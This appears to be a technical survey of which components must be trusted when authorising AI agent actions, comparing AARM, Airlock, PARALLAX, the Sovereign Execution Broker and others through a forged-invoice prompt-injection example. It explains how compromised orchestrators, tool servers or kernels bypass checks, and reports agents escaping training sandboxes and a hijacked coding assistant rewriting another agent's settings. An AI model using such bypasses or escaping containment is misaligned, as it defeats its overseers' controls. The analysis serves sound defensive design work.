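# Which components to trust when authorising an AI agent's actions, and how to manage without trusting the host operating system

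## What it means to trust a component when an agent acts

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Some of these actions are harmless, such as reading a public web page. Others move money, delete records or send documents to strangers, and are often irreversible. Models make mistakes, and an attacker who gets text into a model's input can often steer it, which is called prompt injection. Builders of agents therefore have a part of the system outside the model decide whether a proposed action may take effect.

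That check runs on software and hardware that an attacker can also target. Every design has to rely on some components and can treat the rest as hostile, but published designs differ in which components they trust. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) relies on the host operating system, which runs on the same machine as the agent, and treats the model and the software that drives it as untrusted. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) aims to enforce policy even where the host operating system is hostile.

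### The path of one action

Suppose a company's agent must pay supplier A's invoice for €4,200. One of the documents the agent reads is a forged notice that gives account B, which belongs to a thief, as the supplier's new bank account.

The model reads all this and produces text that requests a payment. The text has no effect by itself. The orchestrator (also called the harness or agent runtime) is the software that runs the model in a loop and passes it context. It turns the text into a tool call and dispatches it. If the system has a check, the call goes to an enforcement point, which allows or blocks it based on the result from a decision point, where the policy is applied. One program may do both jobs. A permitted call goes on to a tool server, often a remote program, which carries out calls for agents over an interface such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool server calls the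 bank, whose ledger is the sink, the last component before the action takes effect.

Errico divides the same path into broader steps (user request, agent reasoning, tool invocation and external effect) and counts the model as part of the orchestration layer. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps. The path is also a loop. In the reference pipeline in *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, the system updates its state after each tool call and then plans the next step, so whatever a tool fetched can shape the next request. The forged notice gets in this way, through an earlier call that fetched it.

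The components on the agent's machine run on a stack of software and hardware that the path does not show. The host operating system gives each program processor time, and its kernel, the privileged core, can read and write the programs' memory. A hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, may run beneath the operating system. Below that are the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and in part keeps running, and then the processor and memory. On an ordinary machine, each layer can alter what runs above it. If the decision point is a process on the same computer as the orchestrator, whoever controls the kernel can change a refusal into a permit without changing the policy. The tool server and the sink usually run on other machines, each with its own stack.

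### Trust as a condition

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose compromise would break a security guarantee. Even a kernel full of bugs is trusted if the guarantee fails whenever the kernel does. The set of trusted components is called the trusted computing base (TCB).

Membership depends on which guarantee one has in mind, and it is easy to slide between two. Dehghantanha puts the model's weights and system prompt inside the TCB, and a few lines earlier calls the model an "untrusted code generator". Both can be right. An operator who wants the agent to choose sensible actions depends on the weights. An operator who wants only to keep forbidden actions from happening may be able to do without them. The second guarantee is the one at issue here, and its general form is conditional. For a set of components T and a policy P:

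*If no component in T is compromised, then P permitted every action that was executed.*

The guarantee no longer applies once any member of T is compromised. Even when it applies, it does not ensure that the supplier gets paid, because a hostile host can usually stall or kill the agent, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude denial of service from their guarantees. It also does not ensure that P is adequate. If P allows every payment under €5,000, a payment of €4,200 to account B is permitted, so the money can be lost even though the guarantee holds.

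The statement also covers every executed action, including those that never reached the enforcement point. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from a security company that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes permission, which is the outcome of a rule, from execution, which is a change in the world. A refusal at one boundary prevents the change only along the route that crosses that boundary. If the orchestrator keeps a copy of the bank password, it can make the payment to B even after the enforcement point refuses it.

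To find T, their method lists every smallest group of parties that could cause the action, counting the power to update software, replace credentials or switch the check off. The conditional guarantee then holds if every group that could cause a forbidden payment includes something in T. Wu and colleagues count by control, so two servers with the same administrator or update key form one "trust domain". If a payment needs approval from two machines, an attacker needs both when they are under separate control, but the second approval adds very little when one person administers them.

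### Anderson's three requirements

The standard account of what a check must be like comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report to the US Air Force. The Air Force had asked the panel how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried most about the malicious user, who already has legitimate access to the machine and can run his own programs on it. An agent under an attacker's influence is in much the same position.

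The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation.

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
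- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) is stricter. It requires the check to apply to the operating system too, and it takes "small enough" to mean capable of being proved correct.

Under the rule about exempt programs, a TCB grows to include anything that can reach the sink without passing the check, even if the designer did not list it. The report's example is Honeywell's GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user program to its own memory, but most of GCOS III ran in a state that suspended the confinement, so the check was not always in force. GCOS III as a whole could not serve as the check either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and testers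 had broken into it several times. A current Linux kernel is far larger. Anyone whose design trusts the host operating system therefore accepts a component that fails the third requirement by a wide margin, and has to argue that the risk is tolerable for other reasons.

The same requirement applies to the decision point. A short rule such as "pay only accounts in the supplier register" can be tested exhaustively, or nearly so. A decision point that uses a second language model to check whether the payment fits the user's intent may catch more bad payments, but it is hard to see how anyone would prove it correct.

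Anderson also listed what the concept leaves out. It assumes that the system knows who its users are, that somebody protects the premises and the communication lines, and that the hardware works.

### The confused deputy

A monitor can meet all three requirements and still allow a harmful action. *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

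The compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file, so the fault did not lie in any single line of code. The case gave us the term "confused deputy" for a component that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who should not have it. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it, so that nobody can name a file without also showing authority over it.

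This problem is acute for agents. The payment tool holds the company's authority to pay, the forged notice supplies the account number, and the bank receives both in one well-formed request from an authorised customer. The equivalent of Hardy's remedy would be to give the agent a token that authorises only a payment of €4,200 to supplier A against this invoice, instead of a general power to pay.

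### Hardware that can hold part of the check

If the operating system fails the third requirement, a designer can move keys or decisions somewhere it cannot access. Such designs often use the same few devices and processor features.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device that holds cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. Software sends it data and receives a signature. An intruder on the host cannot copy the key, but can still get the module to sign a payment to B unless the module's own rules prevent it.

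A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip on the machine, or an equivalent function in the processor or its firmware. It stores keys and keeps a running fingerprint of the software the machine loaded at start-up. Later software can add to that record but cannot return it to an earlier state without a restart.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that shields running code and its memory from the host operating system. The host still allocates processor time, so it can delay or stop the protected code even though it cannot read it.

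In a confidential virtual machine, such protection covers the whole machine, including its kernel and applications, against both the host operating system and the hypervisor. Arm, AMD and Intel each have a version. In Arm's, as Abdollahi and colleagues describe it, a thin layer of trusted firmware controls the protected machine's memory mappings, while the host still allocates resources.

Remote attestation lets a remote party check what software such a machine loaded. The hardware and firmware sign a fingerprint of the initial software together with a fresh challenge, and a verifier compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. A match shows which software started, but not whether that software has bugs or whether anyone has broken into it since.

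A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system, so it can filter traffic independently of the host. *SADRA* (Rasifard, Khojasteh et al., 2026), which is about shared memory in data centres rather than agents, notes that a properly isolated DPU has two of Anderson's properties: every request to another machine passes through it, and host software cannot tamper with it. The paper counts any firmware that can change the card's security state as part of the TCB. The card cannot filter actions that stay on the host, such as deleting a local file, because they never pass through it.

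### What leaves the trusted set and what comes in

It is tempting to think of these devices as shrinking the TCB. Usually they exchange some members for others. Consider two small sets, simplified from the assumptions of Errico and of Abdollahi and colleagues:

H = {policy software, host operating system, hardware}

C = {policy software, second kernel, isolation firmware, attestation verifier, hardware}

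"Policy software" means the decision and enforcement points, which run on the ordinary host in H and in a confidential virtual machine in C. C therefore leaves out the host operating system but adds three components that the virtual machine needs: its own kernel, firmware that keeps the host out, and a verifier supplied with the expected fingerprint. Both H and C omit the ordinary start-up firmware they rely on, and the network, which Errico also trusts.

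Neither C nor H contains the other, so neither guarantee implies the other. If C were a subset of H, its guarantee would be strictly stronger, because fewer things would have to go right. A flaw in the host's kernel breaks H's guarantee but not C's. C's guarantee fails if the isolation firmware has a flaw or if the verifier accepts an outdated fingerprint, but a machine of type H uses neither the firmware nor a verifier.

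The case for C must rest on how exposed its members are, not how many there are. The second kernel in *Airlock* is also Linux, but the agent can reach it only through one device for files and one for connections, whereas an ordinary program can call hundreds of services in the kernel beneath it. This narrower access is an improvement, provided the software behind the two devices handles hostile input correctly, which Abdollahi and colleagues list among their assumptions.

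### Two reasons to distrust a host

Designs that drop the host operating system from T do so for one of two reasons, and it helps to ask which.

One threat is a hostile machine operator, who could be a cloud provider, one of its employees, or somebody who has broken into its management systems. This adversary is present before the agent starts, chooses what software the machine loads, and may be able to open the case. Attestation directly addresses part of this threat by revealing that a machine started with the wrong software.

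The other reason not to trust the host is that the agent may have taken it over. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines, and a report by OpenAI on escapes from several kinds of sandbox during training. The host may have been sound when it started, so an attestation made at start-up would still look fine after the break-in. It helps that the check is outside the machine the agent has captured. *Airlock* covers both adversaries but excludes physical attacks. That exclusion matters little against an escaped agent, which can't physically tamper with the hardware, but it matters a good deal against an operator who owns the building.

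### Four tests for the invoice

For the payment, suppose P permits a transfer only if the account is in the company's supplier register and the amount matches an open invoice. Account A is in the register and B is not. The agent must not be able to edit the register, or the forged notice could lead it to add B and then pay it.

If the model is compromised, meaning it follows the forged notice, it requests a transfer of €4,200 to B. The decision point should refuse the request, and if it doesn't, the design has no working check.

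A compromised orchestrator can also rewrite a correct request, forge a record that the user approved the change of account, or use any credential it holds to bypass the enforcement point. The outcome depends on where the credentials are kept and whether the decision point gets its facts from the orchestrator or elsewhere.

The tool server acts after the policy check, so an attacker who controls it can send the bank a payment to B after the decision point has approved a payment to A. Policy checks earlier on the path cannot detect the substitution. The bank, or a component directly in front of it, must compare what it receives with what the decision point approved, or else the company must have evidence about what software the tool server runs.

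If the host operating system is compromised, what an attacker can do depends on where the decision point and the bank credential are kept. If the decision point is an ordinary process on that host, the attacker can change its verdict, read its keys and edit its logs. If the host can't access either the decision point or the credential, the attacker can still forge and withhold requests, about as much as a hostile orchestrator could do.

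## AARM: the host is trusted, the model and orchestrator are not

Many designs for controlling agents assume that the host operating system is sound and concentrate on the model and the orchestrator. Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), which Errico published in February 2026, is unusually explicit about this. It is a specification that lists what a conforming system must do, without an implementation or measurements. It is therefore good evidence of what designers assume, but not of how well such a system works.

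### One payment through the components

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay supplier A's invoice. The agent has read the forged notice and calls the payment tool with €4,200 and account B.

The action mediation layer intercepts the call before the tool receives it and puts it into a fixed form:

*a* = (*t*, *op*, *p*, *id*, *ctx*, *ts*)

Here *t* is the tool, *op* the operation (a transfer), *p* the parameters (amount and account), *id* the identities involved, *ctx* the session's context so far and *ts* the time. The identities include the user, the service account, the agent session and the privileges each holds at that moment.

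A second component, the context accumulator, supplies *ctx*. After the *n*th action it updates its record:

*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ ∪ {*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, *δ*ₙ}

The new entries are the action, the tool's output *o*ₙ and some derived signals *δ*ₙ, such as how sensitive the data was. This history lets a policy catch harmful combinations of actions. In Errico's example, an agent is allowed to read customer records and send email, but an email to an outsider straight after reading the records looks like a leak.

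The policy engine evaluates the action together with its context. Each rule has a condition, a priority and a decision. Some rules ignore context, so the engine can refuse to delete the production database even if the context includes claims that the chief executive urgently requested it. For other actions, context can change a permission to a refusal, or a refusal to a request for approval.

The engine can make five decisions. It can allow the call, deny it, or change its parameters and let it through. It can also "step up", which holds the call until a person approves it, or defer, which holds the call because the engine does not know enough to decide. Errico requires deferral when a rule refers to a context field that is still empty, when two rules of equal priority disagree, or when a confidence score (if the system computes one) falls below a set threshold. A rule that compares the €4,200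 with the list of open invoices would defer the payment if nobody had loaded the list. Actions that depend on a deferred call's output must also wait. If the call times out, the system must deny it by default. Past a certain number of deferred calls, the system must deny new ones.

AARM also recommends a measure of drift from the user's request *r*₀:

*d*(*r*₀, *a*ₙ) = 1 − cos(embed(*r*₀), embed(*a*ₙ))

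An embedding represents the rough meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so *d* is small when the action resembles the request. This might catch an agent that starts by preparing for a client meeting and ends up reading confidential strategy papers, the case Errico has in mind. It would probably be little help in the invoice example, because payments to A and B differ only in an account number and both closely resemble the user's request.

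AARM signs a receipt for every decision. The receipt contains the action, context, identities, decision and the rule behind it, any approval, and the outcome. Anyone with the public key can check it offline. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the receipt since AARM signed it, but not that the information in it was correct.

### What "partly trusted" means

Errico sorts the components into three groups.

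- Trusted: the AARM system itself, the cryptography and its keys, the policy store and the process for writing policies, and the operating system, network and hardware underneath.
- Untrusted: the model and its outputs, the orchestrator, user inputs, tool outputs, retrieved documents, and the agent's memory.
- Partly trusted: the implementations of tools, and the people who approve actions.

The first two groups fit the usual definition of a trusted component. "Partly trusted" does not, because a component's compromise either breaks a given guarantee or doesn't. The label makes more sense if one separates two guarantees. AARM controls which calls a tool receives and with which parameters, but not what the tool then does. The tool is therefore outside the TCB if the guarantee is that the policy permitted every call that reached a tool, but inside it if the guarantee is that the policy permitted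 every payment the bank made. Operators usually care about the payments, so in practice they have to vet each tool server or find another check downstream of it.

Human approvers belong to the TCB only for the actions that the policy sends to them. When an operator writes "step up" where "deny" would have done, the guarantee depends on a person's judgement, which a flat denial would not require. Errico cites research in which overloaded reviewers approved by reflex and attackers forged the approval prompts. The specification excludes social engineering of approvers and flaws inside tools, so operators who adopt AARM have to handle both themselves.

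### Which operating system?

The trusted list includes "the operating system", but Errico proposes four places to put the authorisation check, and they do not all depend on the same machine.

A gateway sits on the network between the agent and its tools. It can run on a separate computer, so that a compromised kernel under the agent cannot change its decisions. However, the agent must have no other network route to its tools, and the gateway does not cover direct web requests, shell commands or local files. It also receives the user's original request only if another component passes it on. If that component is the orchestrator, the check on the user's intent relies on evidence from a component that AARM treats as hostile.

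The second option is a library inside the agent's own runtime. It has access to the whole conversation, and to the model's reasoning where the framework exposes it, so it can make the best-informed decisions. It also puts a trusted component inside an untrusted one. That may be tolerable if the only threat is a model deceived by a forged notice, since the model only produces text. But an attacker who runs code in the orchestrator could call the tools directly, as Errico concedes, and wouldn't need a kernel flaw to do it.

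A third version puts the check in the host's kernel, using eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small programs there. This version is the hardest to bypass. A kernel monitor can detect that a process opens a connection and writes some bytes, but not that the bytes mean "pay account B". Errico therefore says that it cannot meet the specification alone and should back up one of the other versions.

When a vendor hosts the agent, the customer can only supply a policy service and trust the vendor to consult it before every action. None of the four versions removes the host from the TCB. AARM discusses hardware-backed enforcement only as a research direction.

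### Other designs that trust the host

The same assumption appears, more or less openly, in other recent work. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) includes the host operating system in the TCB, along with the Python interpreter, the storage system and any administrator with direct access to the database. The design is for agents that write their own tools and so keep changing what they can ask for. Its central rule is that such changes must not widen what the agent may affect. Zhang's main test run recorded no unauthorised effects and no false denials (0 out of 119 on each measure). However, the paper disclaims any kernel-grade sandboxing, and some tool servers run as native programs under the host's own account.

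The threat model in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) rules out compromise of the identity provider, decision and enforcement points, signed policies, approval service and evidence store. This list does not include an operating system, but the assumption has to cover whatever the infrastructure runs on. Muruaga's main addition is a ban on specified combinations of actions within a session. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, forced malicious transfers succeeded in 75% of cases without the defence and in none with it. In separate runs, the defence reduced the share of legitimate banking tasks the agent completed from 68.8% to 58.8%, even with simulated human approval.

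*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) ran its decision software as a single process on one Apple workstation, so its results assume that machine's operating system can be trusted. The component that carries out actions accepts only those with a signed permit for that exact action. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and all 10,000 direct calls that skipped the decision software failed. But *Faramesh* also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit. Read literally, this means about 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that nothing can bypass the check.

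*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) trusts the host but isolates the agent from it much more strongly. Each job runs in its own small virtual machine, which has no network card and can reach the outside only through three channels served by a program on the host. A separate signing program must approve each command, connection and file change that the host handles. Real passwords stay on the host, which inserts them into outgoing requests. The design still trusts the operator and the root account (the administrator with full control), and the signer runs on the same host. The first version also omits the extra confinement that the virtual machine software offers for its own process. All 13 end-to-end checks passed, but none tested a hostile host.

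NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, sets the same trust boundary. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle and Shields Control* covers who may restart an agent's gateway or change the sandbox's protections. It trusts the operator, the command-line program on the host, the control software and the container runtime. It treats a compromise of host root as out of scope because whoever has root already controls the sandbox.

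A sound host is not always enough. The NVIDIA page describes a supported arrangement in which the supervisor, the gateway and the agent all run under the same user account. Operating systems separate programs largely by account, so even a kernel that works perfectly could offer little separation between the agent and the gateway. NVIDIA acknowledges that the controller cannot reliably tell a genuine process from a malicious agent's process under that account, and plans to remove the arrangement once the underlying platform allows it.

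### Can a separate process be a trust anchor?

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, makes a stronger claim, comparing a validator named Shield to an HSM or a TPM and calling it a "software trust anchor". The design splits the agent into two processes. One contains the model and has no direct access to files, the shell or tools. The other, the engine, carries out actions after Shield has checked them. Shield applies fixed rules first, then pattern-matching and a small classifier, then a second language model, and finally asks a person. Fokou calls it a trust anchor because it runs in a separate process, its core protections are in compiled code, and the model cannot change it.

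The comparison with an HSM holds if the model is compromised but not if the kernel is, because the kernel isolates the two processes from each other. An attacker who controls the kernel could alter Shield's compiled rules in memory, or bypass Shield and perform the action directly, but could not read the keys in an HSM.

The start-up test in Fokou's implementation has the same weakness. Before doing any work, the agent process tries several actions that a correct sandbox should prevent, such as writing a file on the host, and the system refuses to start if any attempt succeeds. This is a sensible way to catch a misconfigured sandbox, but the kernel reports the result of each attempt, and a hostile kernel can fake the expected refusals.

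Fokou does not really dispute this. The threat model excludes attacks on the host operating system, and Fokou lists as a limitation that the whole scheme fails if the engine does. The argument is therefore consistent, though the term "trust anchor" is too strong.

The tests did not evaluate the kernel either. Fokou sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to Shield to simulate a fully compromised model. The default settings blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the legitimate actions. Fokou had filled gaps in the rules after earlier tests, so these figures may somewhat overstate how well the system works.

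An agent could also reach the host by a more ordinary route, because Shield inspects the command that runs a script but not the script itself. The agent could write a harmful script, get approval to run it, and have the trusted engine start it. Fokou lists this as a limitation, but it also casts doubt on the threat model's assumption that the adversary cannot run code on the host outside the agent system.

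### What recent incidents show about the host

None of these designs would be reliable if agents regularly took over host kernels, but the incidents these papers cite mostly involve other components.

According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by a route that the network filter did not cover. Fokou describes how a hijacked coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, wrote malicious instructions into the settings of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose configuration file was writable. Fokou also cites OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework that did not separate the model from the power to act. In another of Fokou's examples, one sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice got an assistant at an unnamed Fortune 500 company to send the client database to an outside server.

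None of these four accounts describes a compromised host operating system. The sandbox escapes that Abdollahi and colleagues cite, including those OpenAI reported from training, are harder to classify because the word "escape" covers two cases. An agent can get out of a container because somebody gave the container too much access, even though the kernel worked correctly, or it can exploit a flaw in the kernel. Only the second case would count against the assumption that the host can be trusted.

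So there are no clear cases, and the escapes are undecided. This only weakly supports trusting the host, because Ghosh and Fokou describe the incidents second-hand in a sentence or two, and an attacker who controlled the kernel could also delete the traces.

### The case for keeping the assumption

An operator who trusts the host needs no special processor and no service to verify attestations. Fokou's implementation is a single 80-megabyte program for an ordinary personal computer. Muruaga measured a 99th-percentile time of 0.24 milliseconds for a full authorisation check, on an idle laptop processor and without network delays. Designs that remove the host from the TCB, such as Airlock and NVIDIA Sentry, add components that can also fail.

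Better configuration would also have prevented some of the known incidents without changing what the operator trusts. A virtual machine with no network card, as in Tracekit Box, closes the route that the OpenAI agent used. Errico's sample rule against emailing outsiders after reading personal data addresses roughly the kind of leak that occurred at the Fortune 500 company, provided the check covers the channel the assistant used. An organisation that has not taken these steps would probably gain more from them than from confidential hardware.

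The argument gets weaker as agents get better at breaking software. Errico cites research in which agents exploited known vulnerabilities on their own, and Muruaga cites work in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown ones. A general-purpose kernel is large and certainly has flaws, and the agent it is supposed to contain may be looking for them. How much this matters depends on how much of the kernel the agent can reach. Tracekit Box and a tool server running under the host's own account both rely on the host, but the tool server exposes far more of it to an attacker. Trusting the host still seems reasonable when the agent can barely reach it, but much less so when the agent's code runs directly on the same kernel as the check.

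### The invoice under AARM

If only the model is compromised, AARM can stop the payment to B, provided the operator has written the right rule. Errico requires that systems be able to check parameters against a list of permitted values, so a rule that compares the account with the supplier register would deny the transfer. A system that relied on similarity to the user's request would quite likely let it through. If the operator had chosen "step up" for unfamiliar accounts, the outcome would depend on whether the approver also believed the forged notice.

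Some of the other designs would miss the substitution. Ghosh states that Tracekit Box controls which hosts the agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them, so a payment to B passes if the bank is on the permitted list. Muruaga leaves the checking of individual parameters to other mechanisms. The ban on combinations might stop an agent from paying after it has read a document, but an agent has to read an invoice to pay it, and a declared task can lift the ban. An operator could perhaps treat each supplier account as a separate resource and authorise only A's.

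If the orchestrator is compromised, a gateway still refuses account B as long as every route to the bank passes through it. If some route bypasses the gateway, the outcome depends on whether the orchestrator holds the bank password. Errico recommends issuing narrow, short-lived credentials for each action, but makes this optional for basic conformance.

A compromised tool server defeats AARM undetected if it switches the account after the policy engine approves the payment and then reports success. AARM signs a receipt for a payment to supplier A. The signature is valid and the record of the call is accurate, but the money has gone to the thief. The company would find out from its bank statement or from the supplier.

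If an attacker controls the operating system under AARM, the register rule no longer protects anything, and the attacker can also use the signing key to forge receipts. Moving the gateway to another machine prevents this when the attacker controls only the agent's host, but the gateway's own operating system is still in the TCB.

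## Sovereign Execution Broker: the agent side holds no credentials

When an attacker controls the orchestrator under AARM, the outcome can depend on whether the orchestrator holds the bank password. Two linked preprints from June 2026 address this with a design that keeps every production credential away from the agent. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how a proposed action qualifies for a signed certificate. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the component that checks the certificate and then makes the change itself, using a credential the agent never receives.

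Both papers are about agents that administer cloud systems, for example by opening a firewall port. The same scheme works for the invoice if the bank can tell the broker apart from other callers.

### From proposal to certificate

The agent can only submit a proposal. A compiler turns it into a contract, a structured record of the operation, its target, its exact parameters and any limits on them. For the invoice, the contract would specify a transfer of €4,200 from the company's account to account A. An evidence collector then gathers the facts needed for the decision, which here would be the supplier register and the list of open invoices.

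A scorer estimates how much harm the contract *C* could do:

*R*(*C*) = *αB* + *βP* + *γD* + *δI* + *ηU*

*B* stands for how many systems the action affects, *P* for the extra privileges it needs, *D* for the sensitivity of the data, *I* for how hard the action is to reverse and *U* for gaps in the evidence. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents.

The score, together with policy and local law, determines how much review the action gets. Restarting a simple service only has to pass fixed policy rules. Rolling back a deployment also needs votes from several validators, which are separate programs that check whether the action makes sense and sign their results. A firewall change needs human signatures as well, and an agent can never delete audit logs, even with review. An irreversible payment would presumably need human signatures too.

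If the contract passes, a component called the airlock signs a certificate. In the broker paper it has this form:

Ω = (*cid*, *C*, *E*, *T*, *P*ᵥ, *ρ*, *nonce*, *issuer*, *σ*)

- *cid* identifies the contract *C*, which the certificate contains in full.
- *E* is the state of the evidence at the time of the decision.
- *T* is the period during which the certificate is valid.
- *P*ᵥ is the version of the policy that the airlock applied.
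- *ρ* is the value of a global revocation counter at the time of signing.
- *nonce* is a value that the broker will accept only once.
- *issuer* names the airlock, and *σ* is its signature over everything else.

The admission paper's version of the certificate adds the harm score, the review path, the signatures of validators and people, and the identity that will execute the action, but it contains only a fingerprint of the evidence and no nonce. Without a nonce, the paper's listed checks don't expressly stop someone from using a certificate twice before it expires, so the broker paper's version is clearly better for payments.

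### From certificate to change

The orchestrator presents the certificate to the broker with a request to act. The broker proceeds only if eight conditions all hold:

*V* = Φ_sig ∧ Φ_match ∧ Φ_time ∧ Φ_policy ∧ Φ_rev ∧ Φ_drift ∧ Φ_replay ∧ Scopeable

The signature must be genuine (Φ_sig), and the request must match the contract and carry the certificate's identifier and nonce (Φ_match). The certificate must be within its validity period (Φ_time), and its policy version must be current (Φ_policy).

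To check for revocation (Φ_rev), the broker compares *ρ* with the current counter. Operators cancel certificates by advancing the counter, which invalidates every certificate signed earlier. This cancels harmless certificates too, but the broker doesn't have to maintain a list of cancelled ones.

The drift condition (Φ_drift) covers changes in the world since the airlock decided. The broker reads the target's current state and measures its distance from *E*, counting only the facts relevant to the contract. It refuses if the distance exceeds a limit set by policy. If someone had already paid the invoice by hand, this check should catch it.

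For Φ_replay, the broker reserves the nonce in a database before it does anything else. If it then crashes, it treats the certificate as used unless it can prove that no change was made. This default suits payments, since a missed payment is easier to correct than a duplicate.

The last condition, Scopeable, requires that something on the path can enforce every limit in the contract. Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, can restrict a temporary credential to one operation on one firewall group, but not always to one port number. When it can't, the call has to go through a proxy that the broker controls and that checks the call's contents. If no such proxy exists, the broker refuses.

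Once all eight hold, the broker obtains a short-lived credential limited to this contract, makes the change and signs a record of the result. Under AARM, a hostile tool server could switch the account after approval. Here the broker does the tool server's job itself, so an attacker would have to compromise the broker to make the switch.

### What the two papers trust

| Component | Admission paper | Broker paper |
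|---|---|---|
| Agent, including model and orchestrator | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Airlock, policy engine and signing keys | Trusted | Trusted |
| Broker | Trusted | Trusted |
| Revocation service and ledger of records | Trusted | Trusted |
| Target's access controls | Assumed to admit only the broker | Trusted |
| Evidence collector | Untrusted, but the check on signatures is trusted | Live readings of the target may be out of date |
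| Validators | Untrusted | Individually untrusted |
| Compiler, scorer and approval console | Outside the TCB but "security-relevant" | Not listed |
| Human operators | May fail | Untrusted |

The airlock bases its decisions on evidence delivered by the evidence collector, which is untrusted. Each source therefore signs its own data, so a hostile collector cannot invent a register entry. Evidence can still be correctly signed but false, which He and Yu list as a residual risk.

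Suppose the thief breaks into the system where the company registers new suppliers and adds account B. The register signs its contents as usual, the airlock finds B there, and the certificate for a payment to B is genuine. The drift check doesn't help if it reads the same register, because B was there when the airlock decided and still is. Anyone who relies on a rule about the register therefore trusts the register, even though neither paper lists it as a trusted component.

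The "security-relevant" components raise a similar problem. A compromised scorer could rate a dangerous action as harmless and let it skip the stricter review. Policy can set a minimum level of review for certain kinds of action, but where it does not, the scorer belongs in the TCB. A compromised approval console could show a person account A while they sign a contract for account B.

The broker paper treats all administrators as untrusted but relies on access controls that some of them configure. These assumptions are also hard to reconcile, because an administrator who can edit the bank's list of accepted callers can add a caller. Wu and colleagues' counting method would put that administrator in the trusted set.

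### The theorem and its three deployment assumptions

He and Yu state their main result roughly as follows:

*An untrusted agent runtime cannot cause a change in production unless the change matches a valid certificate that is unexpired, unrevoked and unused, the target's state has stayed within the contract's limits, and something on the path can enforce the contract's scope.*

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent causes a change that violates the statement. If the call bypassed the broker, the target refused it. If the call went through the broker, one of the eight conditions failed and the broker issued no credential. The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumptions. Besides the integrity of the trusted components, the proof assumes three things about how an operator sets up the system, and the theorem fails if any one is dropped.

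Neither the agent's runtime nor any wrapper around it may hold a lasting credential that authorises production changes. If an engineer debugging the broker copies its key into the orchestrator's settings and forgets to remove it, the orchestrator can call the bank with that key. The bank accepts calls only from the broker, but it identifies the broker by that key, so it pays B without any certificate.

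**Targets accept changes only from the broker's own role and the temporary sessions the broker issues.** Suppose the orchestrator holds no credential, but the bank also takes payment files from an old payroll program, and any machine on the internal network can send that program a job. The orchestrator sends it a payment to B, and the payroll program, acting as a confused deputy, pays with its own authority.

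**Emergency accounts stay outside the agent path.** Operators need a way to act when the normal process is stuck, so He and Yu let an authorised person sign an emergency request, which the broker executes without an ordinary certificate. Suppose the company has a script that automatically signs such requests for any incident ticket marked critical, and the agent can write tickets. A hijacked agent could then open a critical ticket asking for a payment to B, and the broker would send the money to the thief even though the agent holds no credential and the bank accepts only the broker.

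Each of the first two assumptions partly protects against a failure of the other. An old payment key issued in the orchestrator's own name does no harm as long as the bank refuses every identity except the broker's. The emergency assumption is harder to meet in practice. He and Yu acknowledge that a broker outage blocks every change by an agent. Emergency requests that go through the broker would fail too. A company that wants emergency access during an outage therefore needs an account that the target accepts directly, which is an exception to the rule that only the broker may make changes.

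The theorem does not show that an admitted action was a good idea. If the airlock certifies a harmful contract, the broker will carry it out.

### What He and Yu built and measured

For the admission paper, He and Yu tested a prototype on a single workstation with simulated targets. Three engineers labelled 500 sample contracts with the correct outcome, and the prototype processed the set five times. The median admission time was 1.84 milliseconds with fixed rules and 185 milliseconds with three validators. The prototype's choice of review path agreed with the engineers' labels in 96.8% of cases. The rate of unsafe admissions was 0.4%, and the broker cannot catch these later.

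The broker prototype is about 4,200 lines of code and ran against live AWS services. It added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change, each over 5,000 trials. Reading the firewall's current state for the drift check caused most of the AWS delay. The paper's conclusion gives the total AWS delay as 195 milliseconds. Its text also gives 105.2 milliseconds for obtaining an AWS credential, while its tables give 46.7. This difference accounts for the whole gap between the two totals, so the higher figures may come from an earlier run. Either delay would be negligible for an invoice.

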